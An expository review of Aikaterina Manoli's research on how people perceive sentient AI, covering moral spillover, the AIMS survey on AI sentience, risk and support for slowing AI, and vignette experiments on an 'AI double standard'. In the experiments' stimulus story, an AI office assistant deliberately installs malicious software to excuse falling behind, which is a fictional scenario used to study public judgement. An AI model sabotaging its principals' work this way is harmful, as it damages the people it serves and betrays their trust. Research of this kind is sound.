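# Aikaterina Manoli's research on public perceptions of sentient AI and the AI double standard

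## Manoli's work and the idea of moral spillover

Aikaterina Manoli, who also publishes as Katerina Manoli, is a cognitive neuroscientist who studies how people perceive minds in other people and in machines. She is a research scientist at the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people and societies come to extend moral concern to new kinds of beings, chiefly animals and AI systems. The institute's staff page, *Katerina Manoli*, lists a doctorate from the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences in Leipzig and research posts at the Donders Institute, Harvard, Kyoto and Glasgow. Her brain research concerns how children learn to infer what others think. In *Functional recruitment and connectivity of the cerebellum*, Manoli, Van Overwalle and colleagues (2025) linked the growth of this ability in young children to the cerebellum, a brain region best known for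 controlling movement.

Manoli has done nearly all her work on AI with others, mostly Janet Pauketat, Ali Ladak and Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the institute. She was first of two authors on a review of moral spillover in May 2023, and last of four on a 2024 preprint reporting the AIMS survey, a national survey of US adults. *The AI Double Standard* (2024), by Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, describes two experiments on whether people blame all AIs for what one did. In 2025 she was first author of a study of people who use the chatbots ChatGPT and Replika heavily, and third of four on *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*.

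### The basic terms

In this research, sentience is the capacity for positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering. Pauketat (2026), in *2025 End of Year Summary*, uses "digital mind" for digital systems that appear to have mental faculties such as reasoning, emotion and agency, so a chatbot can count as a digital mind even if it feels nothing. Mind perception occurs when a person attributes thinking or feeling to another being, rightly or wrongly.

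Moral agency is the capacity to act rightly or wrongly. Moral patiency is the status of a being whose treatment matters morally. People can attribute either one without the other. In an experiment that Manoli and colleagues describe, 248 participants read about car accidents and consistently blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver. Someone who blames the car may still see nothing wrong with crushing it for scrap, and so regard it as an agent but not a patient. The moral circle is the boundary around the beings to whom a person or a society gives moral consideration, so it includes patients whether or not they are also agents.

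### Three types of spillover

Manoli and Pauketat (2023) start *Moral Spillover in Human-AI Interaction* from the worry that the well-being of any future sentient AIs will depend partly on whether people extend to them their existing concern for humans and animals. Moral spillover is the transfer of a moral attitude or behaviour from one being or setting to another. Economists use "spillover" for a transaction's effects on outsiders, and epidemiologists use it for a pathogen's jump from its usual host to a new one. As a historical example, the review cites an earlier Sentience Institute report, which found that some anti-slavery activists in the 1800s extended their concern for enslaved people to animals and became some of the first animal rights activists.

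Nilsson and colleagues proposed the taxonomy in 2017 in work on environmental behaviour. In behavioural spillover, doing one thing makes a person more likely to do a different but related thing. For example, someone who greets an AI assistant politely might later protect it from mistreatment. In contextual spillover, the same attitude or behaviour moves to a new setting or target, as when a person who is rude to an AI at home becomes rude to the one at work. In temporal spillover, present attitudes or behaviour affect later ones. A person who deliberately damages one AI may go on damaging AIs, and Manoli and Pauketat suggest that concern for AIs today might improve the treatment of sentient AIs hundreds of years from now.

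These AI cases are illustrations, and most are not based on experiments. For behavioural spillover, the review cites evidence that people who conserved water went on to conserve electricity. For temporal spillover, it cites evidence that people who took up habits such as buying eco-friendly products practised them more often a year later. Its table of 21 examples, four of which involve an AI, covers every combination of the three types of spillover, both between individuals and between groups.

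The temporal category is also rather loose. One of its examples is a person who gives to a charity and then gives to it more often, which most people would call a habit. Manoli and Pauketat notice this in a footnote and mention a narrower definition that would require the concern to reach a different being. The narrower definition seems better, since the review's motivating question is whether concern can reach beings who do not yet receive it.

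### Robot dogs and the relatives of criminals

The main evidence that concern for a living being can extend to a machine comes from children. In a 2016 study by the psychologists Nadia Chernyak and Heather Gary, five- and seven-year-olds who had a dog at home treated a robot dog better than children who didn't have a dog. Manoli and Pauketat take this as a sign that spillover to AIs might happen incidentally, as part of ordinary social life.

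The finding about children with pet dogs is weak evidence of spillover. Chernyak and Gary mainly wanted to compare children's reactions to a robot dog that seemed to move by itself and to one under someone's control, as the title of their 2014 conference version shows: *Autonomous Movement Predicts Children's Moral Regard and Prosocial Behavior*. *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (2021), a literature review, cites the 2016 study for that comparison and not for the finding about pets. Nobody assigned children to grow up with a dog, so the families may have differed in other ways. For example, gentle children may be more likely to persuade their parents to get a dog. The 2023 review is mostly careful about this, but in one place it treats concern for the real dog as the cause of concern for the robot. By 2024, Manoli and colleagues wrote only that the result "may be" a case of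 spillover, which is about as strong a claim as the study's design supports.

Other studies give little reason to expect the same in adults. Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom ran three studies with 415 participants for *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*. Children generally granted robots moral standing, but with age they tended to deny that robots have experiences, and their moral regard for robots fell accordingly. Dog ownership itself made little difference in *Emotion Attribution to a Non-Humanoid Robot in Different Social Situations*, an experiment with questionnaire data from 56 people. Owners rated the robot no more alive than non-owners did. They started with a less negative attitude to interacting with robots, but the difference disappeared once everyone had met one.

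The review cites *Blood is thicker* (Uhlmann, Zhu and colleagues, 2012) on negative spillover. *Blood is thicker* tested whether people think less of a wrongdoer's blood relatives. The evidence comes from experiments with random assignment, but all of it concerns humans.

In the first of three studies, 106 undergraduates read about Sal, a lottery winner whose grandfather had run a factory that badly exploited one family. Sal had inherited nothing. Participants judged whether he should give money to educate that family's children or to a hunger charity. On a nine-point scale where low numbers favoured the family, the average answer was 4.15 when the grandfather was a blood relative and 5.28 when he had married Sal's grandmother but was not related to Sal by blood. In the second study, 191 participants read about two men arrested for a murder caught on camera. Both looked exactly like the killer,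 and they did not know each other, so no personal bond between them could affect the answers. Participants were more willing to keep both men in custody if they were identical twins separated at birth than if they were unrelated look-alikes (3.03 against 4.21 on a seven-point scale, where 1 meant definitely hold them). In the third study, 58 participants read about an adopted man who discovers a link to a war criminal. They rated him as more tainted when the criminal was his biological father (3.57 out of seven) than when the criminal had later married his mother (2.69).

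The differences are moderate, between about half and two thirds of a standard deviation. But even the higher taint score in the last study is below the midpoint of the scale, so the average participant leaned towards denying that the son was tainted at all. Uhlmann and colleagues say explicitly that they are describing an intuition, and they doubt that the educated people they tested would openly endorse guilt by blood. Manoli and Pauketat go further than the data when they describe the criminal's relatives as more likely to "be punished by law", because no study measured punishment. The closest measure was a judgement about holding two suspects, one of them the murderer, while the police looked for more evidence.

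Uhlmann and colleagues also left open two questions relevant to AI. They did not test whether good deeds spread in the same way, and they asked whether taint could extend from relatives to whole groups that people think of as sharing an essence.

### What helps or hinders transfer

Manoli and Pauketat list factors that might make spillover more or less likely. The table gives the main ones, with the kind of research behind each.

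| Factor | Finding cited in the review | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Prior attitudes | After contact with a robot, people who already disliked robots became more negative about all robots | Robots |
| Personality | Extroverted and open people carried trust in one robot over to robots in general | Robots |
| Group membership | People refused an instruction to switch off a robot teammate | Robots |
| Perceived autonomy | Interacting with a highly autonomous AI made AIs in general seem more threatening | Robots and AI |
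| Ease of use | Liking for a useful, easily operated service robot spread to other robots | Robots |
| Similarity | One green habit led to another more often when the two were alike, such as switching off a light and a computer | Environmental behaviour |
| Self-identity | Green habits spread more among people who saw themselves as caring about the environment | Environmental behaviour |
| Perceived impact | One ethical purchase led to another more often among people who thought such purchases made a difference | Consumer behaviour |

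Similarity is the factor whose meaning has changed most from the environmental studies, where it refers to a likeness between two actions, while for AI the more interesting likeness is between two beings. Manoli and Pauketat suspect that concern for a dog that extends to a robot dog might not extend to a language model with no body. They recognize the danger that, if people respond to appearance, a sentient algorithm might not receive the concern its sentience would justify. They leave it to future research whether an AI must resemble humans to some minimum degree before concern will transfer.

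The researchers also have a theoretical reason to expect spillover to occur more easily with human-like AIs. Under the "computers are social actors" framework, people respond socially and automatically to machines that talk, react or do human jobs. However, the studies cited in support mostly examine spillover in the opposite direction, from machines to people. In one, people who had interacted with a generous robot gave more to other humans.

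The evidence on group membership is mixed. Refusing to switch off a robot teammate shows loyalty to that robot, but not that the loyalty extends to other robots. The review cites preliminary research in which warmth towards a robot friend spread to robots in general. But people also identified less with a team made up mostly of robots, and Manoli and Pauketat infer that an "us versus them" reaction could block spillover when humans are the minority. The evidence on autonomy is also mixed. The table lists it as a source of threat, but in Chernyak and Gary's study a robot dog that seemed autonomous received more moral consideration.

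Another limitation of the robot findings is that most of them concern liking, trust or willingness to interact. A person can like a robot vacuum cleaner without thinking that anyone could wrong it. Manoli and Pauketat say in a footnote that they use "moral" and "prosocial" interchangeably because so much of the robotics literature studies prosocial behaviour. The choice is understandable, but it makes the evidence on moral concern look larger than it was. The next year, Manoli and colleagues wrote that there had been no studies yet of moral spillover in attitudes towards AI.

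### From intention to action

Even where concern transfers, people may not act on it, a problem psychologists call the intention-action gap. A person could agree that sentient AIs belong in the moral circle and still not vote for a ban on discriminating against them. The evidence for the gap again comes from research on environmental behaviour. A meta-analysis found that people who adopt one green behaviour tend to form the intention to adopt similar ones, but do not necessarily follow through. Most studies of human-AI interaction had measured intentions rather than behaviour, so the size of the gap for AI was unknown.

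Manoli and Pauketat consider two main ways to encourage spillover. One is contact, a long-standing idea in research on prejudice between human groups. In a 2010 study by Stafford and colleagues, friendly contact with a robot improved attitudes toward that robot and robots in general. Other researchers reported similar gains when a person and a robot exchanged details of their lives, and even when people only imagined a pleasant encounter. But negative attitudes sometimes persist after a good interaction, and as the table shows, meeting a robot can strengthen them.

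The other proposal is to work on core beliefs, the strong and long-held beliefs people have about themselves and the world. Manoli and Pauketat think this might be more effective, because such beliefs seem to help people act on their intentions. They cite a study in which people who saw exercise as part of their identity were better at acting on plans to exercise, and environmental research in which promoting core beliefs increased spillover between green behaviours. They cite no test of the idea on AI, so the intervention they rate more highly has less direct evidence than the other. They advise against using guilt, which has backfired in environmental campaigns, though they note that nobody had tried it with AI either.

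Manoli and Pauketat acknowledge that there was no evidence of a lasting change in moral concern for AIs. The robot interventions had used small samples and few kinds of machine, had looked only at short-term effects, and often had other purposes, such as improving user experience. The lack of long-term evidence matters most for temporal spillover, which the hopes for future AIs depend on. The two researchers call for studies that follow the same people over time.

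### Conduct and moral concern

The review also has a normative premise, again in a footnote. Manoli and Pauketat hold that an AI's well-being is tied to its moral patiency, not its moral agency. Whether an AI can tell right from wrong, how it acts and how its makers programmed it do not necessarily change whether it deserves moral concern. People would owe decent treatment even to an AI that cared nothing for morality, provided it was a moral patient. The premise does not settle which AIs, if any, are moral patients. It is a fairly modest claim, and most people would accept the human equivalent, that robbing a thief is still wrong.

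In practice, people's moral concern for others depends partly on how those others behave. Manoli and colleagues cite four experiments by Yu and colleagues in which 421 participants withheld sympathy from people who had behaved immorally and now needed help, even when the misconduct had not caused their trouble. If people react to machines in the same way, an AI that misbehaves could lose moral concern, even though the review's premise is that its conduct is irrelevant to that concern.

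## What a national survey found about sentient AI, AI risk and slowing development

How much moral concern AIs could lose depends on how much people have for them now. The Sentience Institute has measured that concern since 2021 with the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of US adults. Anthis, Pauketat, Ladak and Manoli released the main paper on its early results as a preprint in 2024 and published it in 2025 at CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction.

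Manoli, the paper's fourth author, presumably helped with its analysis or writing, but did not design the survey. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis credit the 2021 questionnaire to themselves and Jamie Harris in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (2022), and the institute's reports on the two 2023 waves do not list Manoli among the people who ran them.

### How the survey works

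The paper combines three survey waves with 3,500 respondents in total. The institute surveyed 1,232 adults in November and December 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, and another 1,169 in April and May 2023. In a supplement between May and July 2023, it asked 1,099 more people a different set of questions, mainly about AI risk and safety. Each wave had a new sample, so the data show how average opinion changed but not which people changed their minds.

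Respondents came from online panels run by Ipsos and other companies, with quotas for age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income. The researchers then gave more weight to answers from underrepresented groups so that the sample matched census estimates on all six characteristics. Weighting loses some precision, so the 1,232 responses from 2021 were about as precise as 942 unweighted ones. The 2023 samples needed much less correction.

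The questionnaire defined its main terms, including "robots/AIs", which covered robots, problem-solving computer programs and virtual copies of human brains, whether they exist now or only in the future. It did not define "moral circle" or "welfare", and Pauketat and colleagues accept that some respondents may have misunderstood these terms.

Before collecting the 2021 data, the researchers registered their methods and their predictions of the results. They gave each prediction as a range that they were 80% confident would contain the true figure. The public showed more moral consideration for AIs than the researchers had predicted. Registering the predictions kept hindsight from influencing them, but comparing them with the results is a fairly weak measure of how surprising the results were, because only four people made predictions. The published comparison uses just two of the four, since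 the other two had not counted "somewhat agree" as agreement. Forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus also guessed too low.

### Belief in sentience and concern for AIs

In 2023, 18.8% of respondents said that some existing AI was sentient, 39.0% were not sure, and about 42% said no. In the supplement, about 10% said that ChatGPT was sentient.

Respondents agreed more readily with general principles than with more demanding statements. In 2021, 74.9% agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, but only 48.3% agreed that they belong in the moral circle, and about a quarter called AI welfare one of the most important social issues. Respondents gave clearly more consideration to animals and the environment than to sentient AIs. They opposed torturing sentient AIs, but few would consider joining a demonstration against their mistreatment. These answers fit the gap between intention and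 action that Manoli and Pauketat described in their review, although a survey cannot measure what people would do.

In the main 2023 survey, 37.7% of respondents supported legal rights for sentient AIs, compared with 26.8% in the supplement, which asked about all AIs. The word "sentient" may not explain the difference of 11 percentage points, because respondents were not randomly assigned to one wording or the other. The two questions went to different people, a month or two apart. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) explain in *Public Opinion on AI Safety* that the main survey had a clear moral framing, while the supplement was clearly framed around risk and safety. The supplement also asked about risk before it asked about the treatment of AIs.

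Even on an identically worded statement, "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs," agreement was 61.5% in the main survey and 69.5% in the supplement. With margins of error of about three points, chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The context of the survey could therefore account for a good part of the gap on legal rights too. Experiments that randomly vary whether an AI is sentient are a better way to measure the effect of sentience.

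It is also hard to tell whether support for the ban reflects moral concern for AIs. Pauketat and colleagues partly based their questions on the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's proposal to stop work on artificial consciousness in order to avoid creating new suffering. A respondent might support a ban for that reason, or because sentient machines sound dangerous. In the supplement, people who favoured bans tended to express less concern for how AIs are treated, which suggests that fear was the more common motive.

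### People with no opinion

Most of the agreement percentages exclude respondents who chose "no opinion". In 2021, an average of 17% chose it for statements about how to treat sentient AIs, 18% for statements about protecting them through policy or activism, and 15% for statements about bans, compared with only 4% for statements about animals.

Leaving out people with no opinion raises the reported percentages substantially. If 17% had no opinion about whether sentient AIs deserve respect, the 74.9% who agreed were about 62% of the whole sample. If as many people had no opinion in 2023 as in 2021, the 37.7% for legal rights becomes about 31% of everyone, and the 61.5% for a ban on sentient AI becomes about 52%. These figures are approximate because the no-opinion rates are averages over groups of statements. The exclusion also inflates disagreement, so it does not favour one side, but the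 61.5% figure still overstates the share of all Americans who want a ban.

Pauketat and colleagues handled "no opinion" answers differently when they averaged several statements into an index, coding them as 4 on the seven-point scale, halfway between disagreement and agreement. This keeps everyone in the analysis but assumes that having no view is the same as having a neutral one.

### What changed between 2021 and 2023

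Four of the survey's indices rose between the two main waves. People attributed more mental capacity to existing AIs, felt more threatened by AI, and were more supportive of bans on sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids. They also expressed more moral concern for 11 kinds of AI, from factory robots to exact digital copies of human brains. The share who believed that some current AI is sentient stayed about the same, as did support for individual statements about how people should treat sentient AIs in general.

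The institute's original report, *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023), was more cautious about these changes than the later paper. It made 93 comparisons with 2021 and found nine statistically significant changes after correcting for the number of tests. Without that correction, about five comparisons would look significant even if nothing had changed. Among the 11 kinds of AI, the report identifies a significant increase in concern only for animal-like companion robots. It describes public opinion as largely consistent across the two years.

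The two accounts are compatible, because an index can detect a small shift across many questions. But "moral concern increased" is too broad a summary. The preprint's abstract illustrates the increase with the 71% who agreed in 2023 that sentient AIs deserve respect, even though that figure was down from 74.9% in 2021. The drop was not statistically significant. Support for welfare standards also fell slightly. Pauketat and colleagues worry that people feel more for particular AIs without supporting more protection for them, and compare this with the way people treat farmed animals.

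### Worry about AI and support for slowing it

The supplement's questions covered the pace and dangers of AI development. The table shows the main results from 2023 and the group each percentage describes.

| Statement or question | Result | Percentage of |
|---|---|---|
| AI development is too fast | 48.9% | All respondents |
| Support for regulation that slows AI development | 71.0% | Those with an opinion |
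| Support for banning general AI smarter than humans | 63% | Those with an opinion |
| Support for a ban on data centers large enough to train such AI | 64% | Those with an opinion |
| AI is likely to cause human extinction | 47.9% | Those with an opinion |
| Concern that AI will end the human race | 52% | All respondents |
| Support for a six-month pause, after the case for it | 69.1% | All respondents |
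| Support for a six-month pause, after the case against it | 65.9% | All respondents |

Although only 48.9% of respondents thought AI was moving too fast, 71.0% wanted regulation to slow it. This is partly because the 48.9% is a share of all respondents, including those who were unsure. According to the Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*, 30% considered the pace fine, 2.5% thought it too slow and 19% were uncertain, so about 60% of those with a definite view said "too fast".

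Much of the remaining difference is probably agreement bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. The supplement also included the opposite statement, "I oppose government regulation that slows AI development", and 37% agreed with it. If everyone had answered consistently, about 29% would have agreed, since 71% agreed with the supporting statement. Some people almost certainly agreed with both. On the negative statement, 63% did not oppose slowing AI, which is close to the 60% who called the pace too fast. Around six in ten people with an opinion is therefore a safer estimate of support than seven in ten, though still a clear majority.

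The two pause questions, which the supplement took from the polling company YouGov, differ in the arguments they present. One described an open letter in which more than 1,000 technology leaders called for a pause of at least six months and warned of "profound risks". The other added the critics' reply that AI research could bring "enormous social and economic benefits". Support for a pause was only about three points lower after the critics' argument, which suggests that support did not depend much on which argument people had just read. But this is a weak test, because the second version still described the proposal for a pause, and if the same people answered both questions, some may have repeated their first answer to stay consistent.

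Polls by other organizations show larger differences. AI Impacts, a research group on the future of AI, lists a YouGov poll in which 80% strongly or somewhat supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. In a poll for the AI Policy Institute, which AI Impacts describes as a pro-caution advocacy organization, 49% supported a legally enforced pause on advanced AI research and 25% opposed it. The YouGov answers add up to 99%, so respondents apparently could not say they were unsure, while about a quarter of people in the other poll took neither side. Among those who took a side, about 66% supported the enforced pause. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two polls comes from how they handled undecided people.

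Nearly half of those with an opinion agreed that AI is "likely" to cause human extinction, but this figure should be read more loosely. It counts "somewhat agree" as agreement, and many people may have used the statement to express general unease. The institute's own *AI Policy Insights* describes these respondents as "concerned" that extinction is likely, which is not quite what they agreed to.

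People also worry about AI much less in daily life than that figure suggests. Jamie E and Moss (2024), in *Pulse 2024*, asked 4,890 US adults how much they worried about the negative effects of AI in their daily lives. 19% said not at all and 41% only a little, while 3% worried nearly all the time. These answers make it doubtful that half the public firmly expects extinction, although a person can think that AI might be catastrophic and seldom think about it, much as people do with nuclear war.

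### Results since 2023

The AIMS survey ran again in November and December 2024. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026), which Manoli did not co-author, reports the results. In the representative sample of 1,099 people, 17% said that sentient AI already existed and 38% were unsure, almost the same as in 2023. Support for a ban on developing sentient AI rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in the main 2023 survey and 66% in 2024. Opposition to building sentient AI therefore seems to have grown without an increase in the belief that it already exists. The 2023 supplement found 69.5% support for a ban, but the question appeared in a different context there, so the lower 2024 figure is not evidence that support fell.

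Pauketat mentions another wave and a further supplement in 2025, but gives no results from them.

Independent polls from 2024 and 2025 support the finding that people are uneasy about AI. The second wave of the Pulse survey, reported in *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence*, found more worry in 2024 and 2025 than in 2023. Its analysts also estimate that over two thirds of US adults would prefer statements about AI's risks to one in favour of accelerating it. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline* (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025. It found that 48.6% saw AI as very or extremely risky for society, and 34.7% saw it as that risky for the average American. These results concern risk in general, so they cannot confirm what AIMS found about sentience.

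### A representative sample and Prolific

In 2024 the institute also gave the AIMS questionnaire to 1,510 people on Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies and is popular with researchers, including those who study digital minds. Pauketat and colleagues chose the platform's "Representative Sample" option, which sets quotas for age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation but not for education, income or region.

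The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the survey's questions. In the Prolific sample, 57% supported a ban on sentient AI and 11% believed that sentient AI already existed, compared with 66% and 17% in the representative sample. Prolific users also attributed less mind to AIs, showed less moral concern and felt less threatened. They had more experience with the technology. For example, 64% had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% in the representative sample. They were also more liberal, more educated and less religious.

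Pauketat and colleagues used a statistical method that splits the gap between two groups into a part due to their measured characteristics and a part due to everything else. Characteristics such as age, politics and exposure to AI explained only 4.3% of the gap in moral concern and 7.6% of the gap in the index that includes the ban. For several other measures, adjusting for these characteristics made the gap wider. People with more exposure to AI usually express more concern for it, yet Prolific users had more exposure and less concern.

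The cause is therefore unknown. The representative sample scored higher on both concern for AIs and fear of them, so its members may simply have been more inclined to agree with statements or choose high numbers. If so, the Prolific figures might be closer to the truth on some questions, even though the Prolific sample matches the census less well. Both groups consist of people who volunteer for online surveys. A reply under the forum version of the report, *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes*, mentions unknown sampling biases in online samples generally and estimates that Ipsos costs 40 to 50% more and takes about twice as long.

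The comparison matters most for claims about how many people hold a view. An experiment on Prolific can still show that one version of a story changes opinions more than another, because random assignment spreads the platform's unusual users evenly between the versions. The change might be larger or smaller among the general public.

### Lessons for designers and policymakers

Manoli and her coauthors argue in the CHI paper that making AI safe and beneficial requires both technical research and an understanding of how people perceive digital minds. The data support this in at least one respect. A company that releases a chatbot should expect a substantial minority of its users to think some AI is sentient, and many more to be unsure, whatever its engineers believe.

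The survey is less useful for deciding how designers should respond. The most relevant evidence is an analysis in the 2023 supplement of how people rated 14 possible capacities of language models. Ratings of friendliness grouped with ratings of rationality and analytical thinking, while ratings of emotions and feelings formed a separate group. A friendly manner may therefore not be enough to convince people that a chatbot feels anything. But the supplement did not vary how friendly a chatbot was, so testing this would require an experiment.

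The Sentience Institute concludes that policymakers can expect public support for strong proposals to reduce AI risk. This seems right, since majorities favoured slowing AI under several wordings. Respondents also supported government regulation, even though they trusted governments less than any other part of the AI system they were asked about, including companies and engineers. *Public Opinion and the Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) examines how trust relates to support for regulation, and Pauketat reports that both trust and perceived risk predict that support. But respondents could agree with a ban without facing its consequences, and the survey statements did not mention higher prices, lost medical advances or foreign competition. Support might shrink if a real bill drew attention to these drawbacks.

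Pauketat and colleagues also warn that publicity about AI risk could reduce moral concern for AIs. In the 2023 supplement, people who saw more risk in AI tended to care less about its treatment. In 2021, however, caution about sentient AI was uncorrelated with moral consideration and was linked only to lower expectations that AI welfare would matter in the future, so the supplement report's claim that the pattern appears in every wave is too strong. These findings are all correlational, and the researchers call for experiments.

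The institute goes further and writes that the public is "accurately detecting" potential catastrophic risks, but opinion data cannot support that claim. In the same supplement, the median respondent who gave a date expected artificial general intelligence in two years and human-level AI in five, though neither term was defined. Legislators can use such answers to judge which laws voters would accept, but they need evidence about AI systems to show that the laws are needed.

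## Experiments on blaming all AIs for the actions of one

Manoli and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether one AI's misconduct lowers people's opinion of other AIs, and whether one human's misconduct does the same for other humans. Unlike opinion surveys, the experiments could show whether such misconduct makes people think worse of AIs. *The AI Double Standard*, which reports both experiments, was published in a journal of the Association for Computing Machinery in March 2025.

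### The story and the scales

Both studies are vignette experiments, in which participants read randomly assigned versions of a short story and then answer questions. The story is about an office assistant whose job is to do calculations, solve problems, and find and summarize information. The assistant is either a human or an AI and acts either immorally or neutrally, which makes four versions. In each, the assistant downloads software onto company equipment on the day of an important deadline. In the immoral versions, the assistant deliberately installs malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. The damage disrupts everyone else's work, and many employees are scolded for poor performance. In the neutral versions, the assistant follows standard procedure to download specialized software, and the day passes normally.

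Participants then rated the assistant and the group it belonged to on three scales from 1 to 7. Six items measured negative moral agency, for example how likely the assistant was to do something illegal. Another six measured positive moral agency, for example how likely it was to save someone in danger at some risk to itself. The third scale measured moral patiency with six statements adapted from the AIMS survey, such as that the assistant deserves respect.

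The agency items measure how participants expect someone to behave. A high negative score for AIs in general therefore means a participant expects them to behave badly, which is not quite the same as blaming them for what one AI did.

The researchers registered three hypotheses in advance: misconduct would worsen ratings of the assistant, it would also worsen ratings of the assistant's group, and the effect on the group would differ between AIs and humans. They did not predict whether that effect would be larger for AIs or for humans.

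### Study 1: chatbot and human assistants

In Study 1, 720 US adults from Prolific read about an unnamed chatbot assistant or an unnamed human personal assistant. They then rated chatbot assistants or human assistants in general, whichever matched their story.

People thought worse of both chatbot and human assistants after the immoral story than after the neutral one. Negative agency was 1.19 points higher for chatbots and 0.82 points higher for humans, while moral patiency was 0.37 points lower for chatbots and 0.36 points lower for humans. None of the differences between chatbots and humans was statistically significant, so the results did not support the third hypothesis.

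The difference in negative agency was in the direction of a double standard and fairly close to significance (p = 0.07), so the lack of a significant difference isn't good evidence that people treat the two groups alike.

### Study 2: Ezal

Study 2 used the same story with 684 new participants, but the assistant was now named Ezal. The researchers chose the name after a pilot study with 124 people because it sounded less human than "Jordan" and less like a machine than "XZ103". The story described Ezal as either "a human assistant" or "a smart artificial assistant". Participants rated Ezal, AIs in general and humans in general.

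The table gives the preprint's average ratings of each group after the neutral story and after the immoral one. The ratings of AIs come from participants who read about an AI, and the ratings of humans come from those who read about a human.

| Group | Negative agency | Positive agency | Patiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: chatbot assistants | 2.74 to 3.93 | 5.05 to 4.08 | 3.82 to 3.45 |
| Study 1: human assistants | 2.67 to 3.49 | 4.63 to 4.40 | 5.89 to 5.53 |
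| Study 2: all AIs | 2.51 to 3.61 | 4.95 to 4.73 | 4.28 to 3.65 |
| Study 2: all humans | 4.05 to 4.15 | 4.44 to 4.50 | 6.59 to 6.34 |

Ezal's misconduct raised ratings of AIs' negative agency by 3.61 − 2.51 = 1.10 points when Ezal was an AI. When Ezal was human, it raised ratings of humans' negative agency by 4.15 − 4.05 = 0.10 points, which could easily be due to chance. The main result is the difference between these two effects, 1.10 − 0.10 = 1.00 point on a scale from 1 to 7. Based on the published standard errors, its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.6 to 1.4, so the effect is likely sizeable even at the low end.

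Spillover among AIs was no stronger in Study 2 than in Study 1 (1.10 points versus 1.19). The double standard appeared because spillover among humans fell from 0.82 points to 0.10. The main question is therefore why people did not generalize from a human called Ezal to humanity.

Reading about a malicious individual worsened participants' views of AIs more than their views of humans. Manoli and colleagues write that participants judged AIs "more harshly," but even after reading about a malicious AI, participants gave AIs a lower negative score (3.61) than humans got in either version of the story (4.05 and 4.15). People started out expecting AIs to behave better than humans, and one bad AI removed about two thirds of that advantage.

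The asymmetry in moral patiency is smaller, at 0.38 points. Concern for AIs fell by 0.63 points and concern for humans by 0.25. The researchers report no significant fall for humans, but this result is doubtful because their test pooled the spread of answers across all four versions of the story, and answers about AIs varied far more than answers about humans. With the human ratings alone, the fall would be about three and a half times its standard error, which is normally clear evidence of an effect. Many participants must also have rated humans at or near 7, the top of the scale, where a small loss of regard may not register. It is safer to conclude only that AIs lost more patiency than humans did.

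Participants thought AIs in general deserved less moral consideration because of something one fictional AI had done. This drop in perceived moral patiency is still the result most relevant to the concern about future sentient AIs raised in the review.

### Errors in the preprint

The positive agency results need more care because some of the preprint's figures are inconsistent. For Study 2, it gives averages for AIs of 4.95 and 4.73 in the two versions, but an overall average of 4.71, which is lower than both. An average of about 4.47 after the immoral story, instead of 4.73, would fit the overall figure. It would also make the fall for AIs 0.48 points instead of 0.22, and the asymmetry 0.54 instead of 0.28. The preprint gives the same test statistic, 28.50, for this asymmetry and the one in negative agency, which looks like a copying mistake. Recalculating it with 4.47 gives about 11, which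 is still highly significant.

The two neutral averages for positive agency in Study 1 seem to be swapped. As printed, ratings fell by 0.97 points for chatbot assistants and 0.23 for human assistants, a large difference that contradicts the reported finding of no asymmetry. If the neutral average is 5.05 for humans and 4.63 for chatbots, both overall averages come out right and the drops are similar, at 0.65 for humans and 0.55 for chatbots.

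The averages for the individual assistant's moral patiency in Study 1 are unusable. Three of the four repeat the figures for the group. The remaining one would mean that sabotaging the office increased moral concern for the chatbot, but the text reports a decrease.

None of this affects the one-point asymmetry in Study 2, where the averages are consistent with the reported test. The researchers put their data online, so anyone can recover the correct values.

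### Judgments of the individual wrongdoer

The preprint's text also misdescribes how participants judged the assistant itself. In Study 1, average negative agency rose less for the chatbot (from 2.63 to 4.53) than for the human (from 2.67 to 5.30), but the text reports the reverse. The human also lost more positive agency. In Study 2, Ezal's negative agency rose by about the same amount whether Ezal was an AI (2.79 points) or a human (2.88 points), and the human Ezal lost more positive agency and more patiency. The paper's discussion also reverses these last two results.

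Participants judged the individual AI no more harshly than the individual human, and less harshly on several measures, so the double standard applies only to how they judged AIs as a group.

This fits other work on individual blame. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, gave 628 people stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine each acted independently. Participants blamed whichever one had broken a norm, regardless of whether it was the human or the machine. In the last study, the more participants blamed one, the less they blamed the other. Earlier results are less consistent. In the self-driving car experiment that Manoli and colleagues cite, people blamed the car more than a human driver. But in Stuart and Kneer's study of 513 people, participants blamed an AI less than a human or a corporation for a harmful decision. Stuart and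 Kneer think people look for a human to hold responsible, such as the machine's creator.

Manoli and colleagues did not ask about creators or employers. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) examines how people divide causal responsibility among an AI, its users and its developers. A similar question about Ezal would show whether people who think worse of AIs in general also think worse of the companies that make them.

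### Whether people see AIs as all alike

Manoli and colleagues suggest that the double standard arises because people see AIs as more alike than humans are. Psychologists have long found that people see more variety within their own group than in other groups. Participants know many humans, good and bad, so they learn little about the rest from one bad human assistant. They may think of AIs as one kind of thing and so treat one AI's conduct as evidence about all of them.

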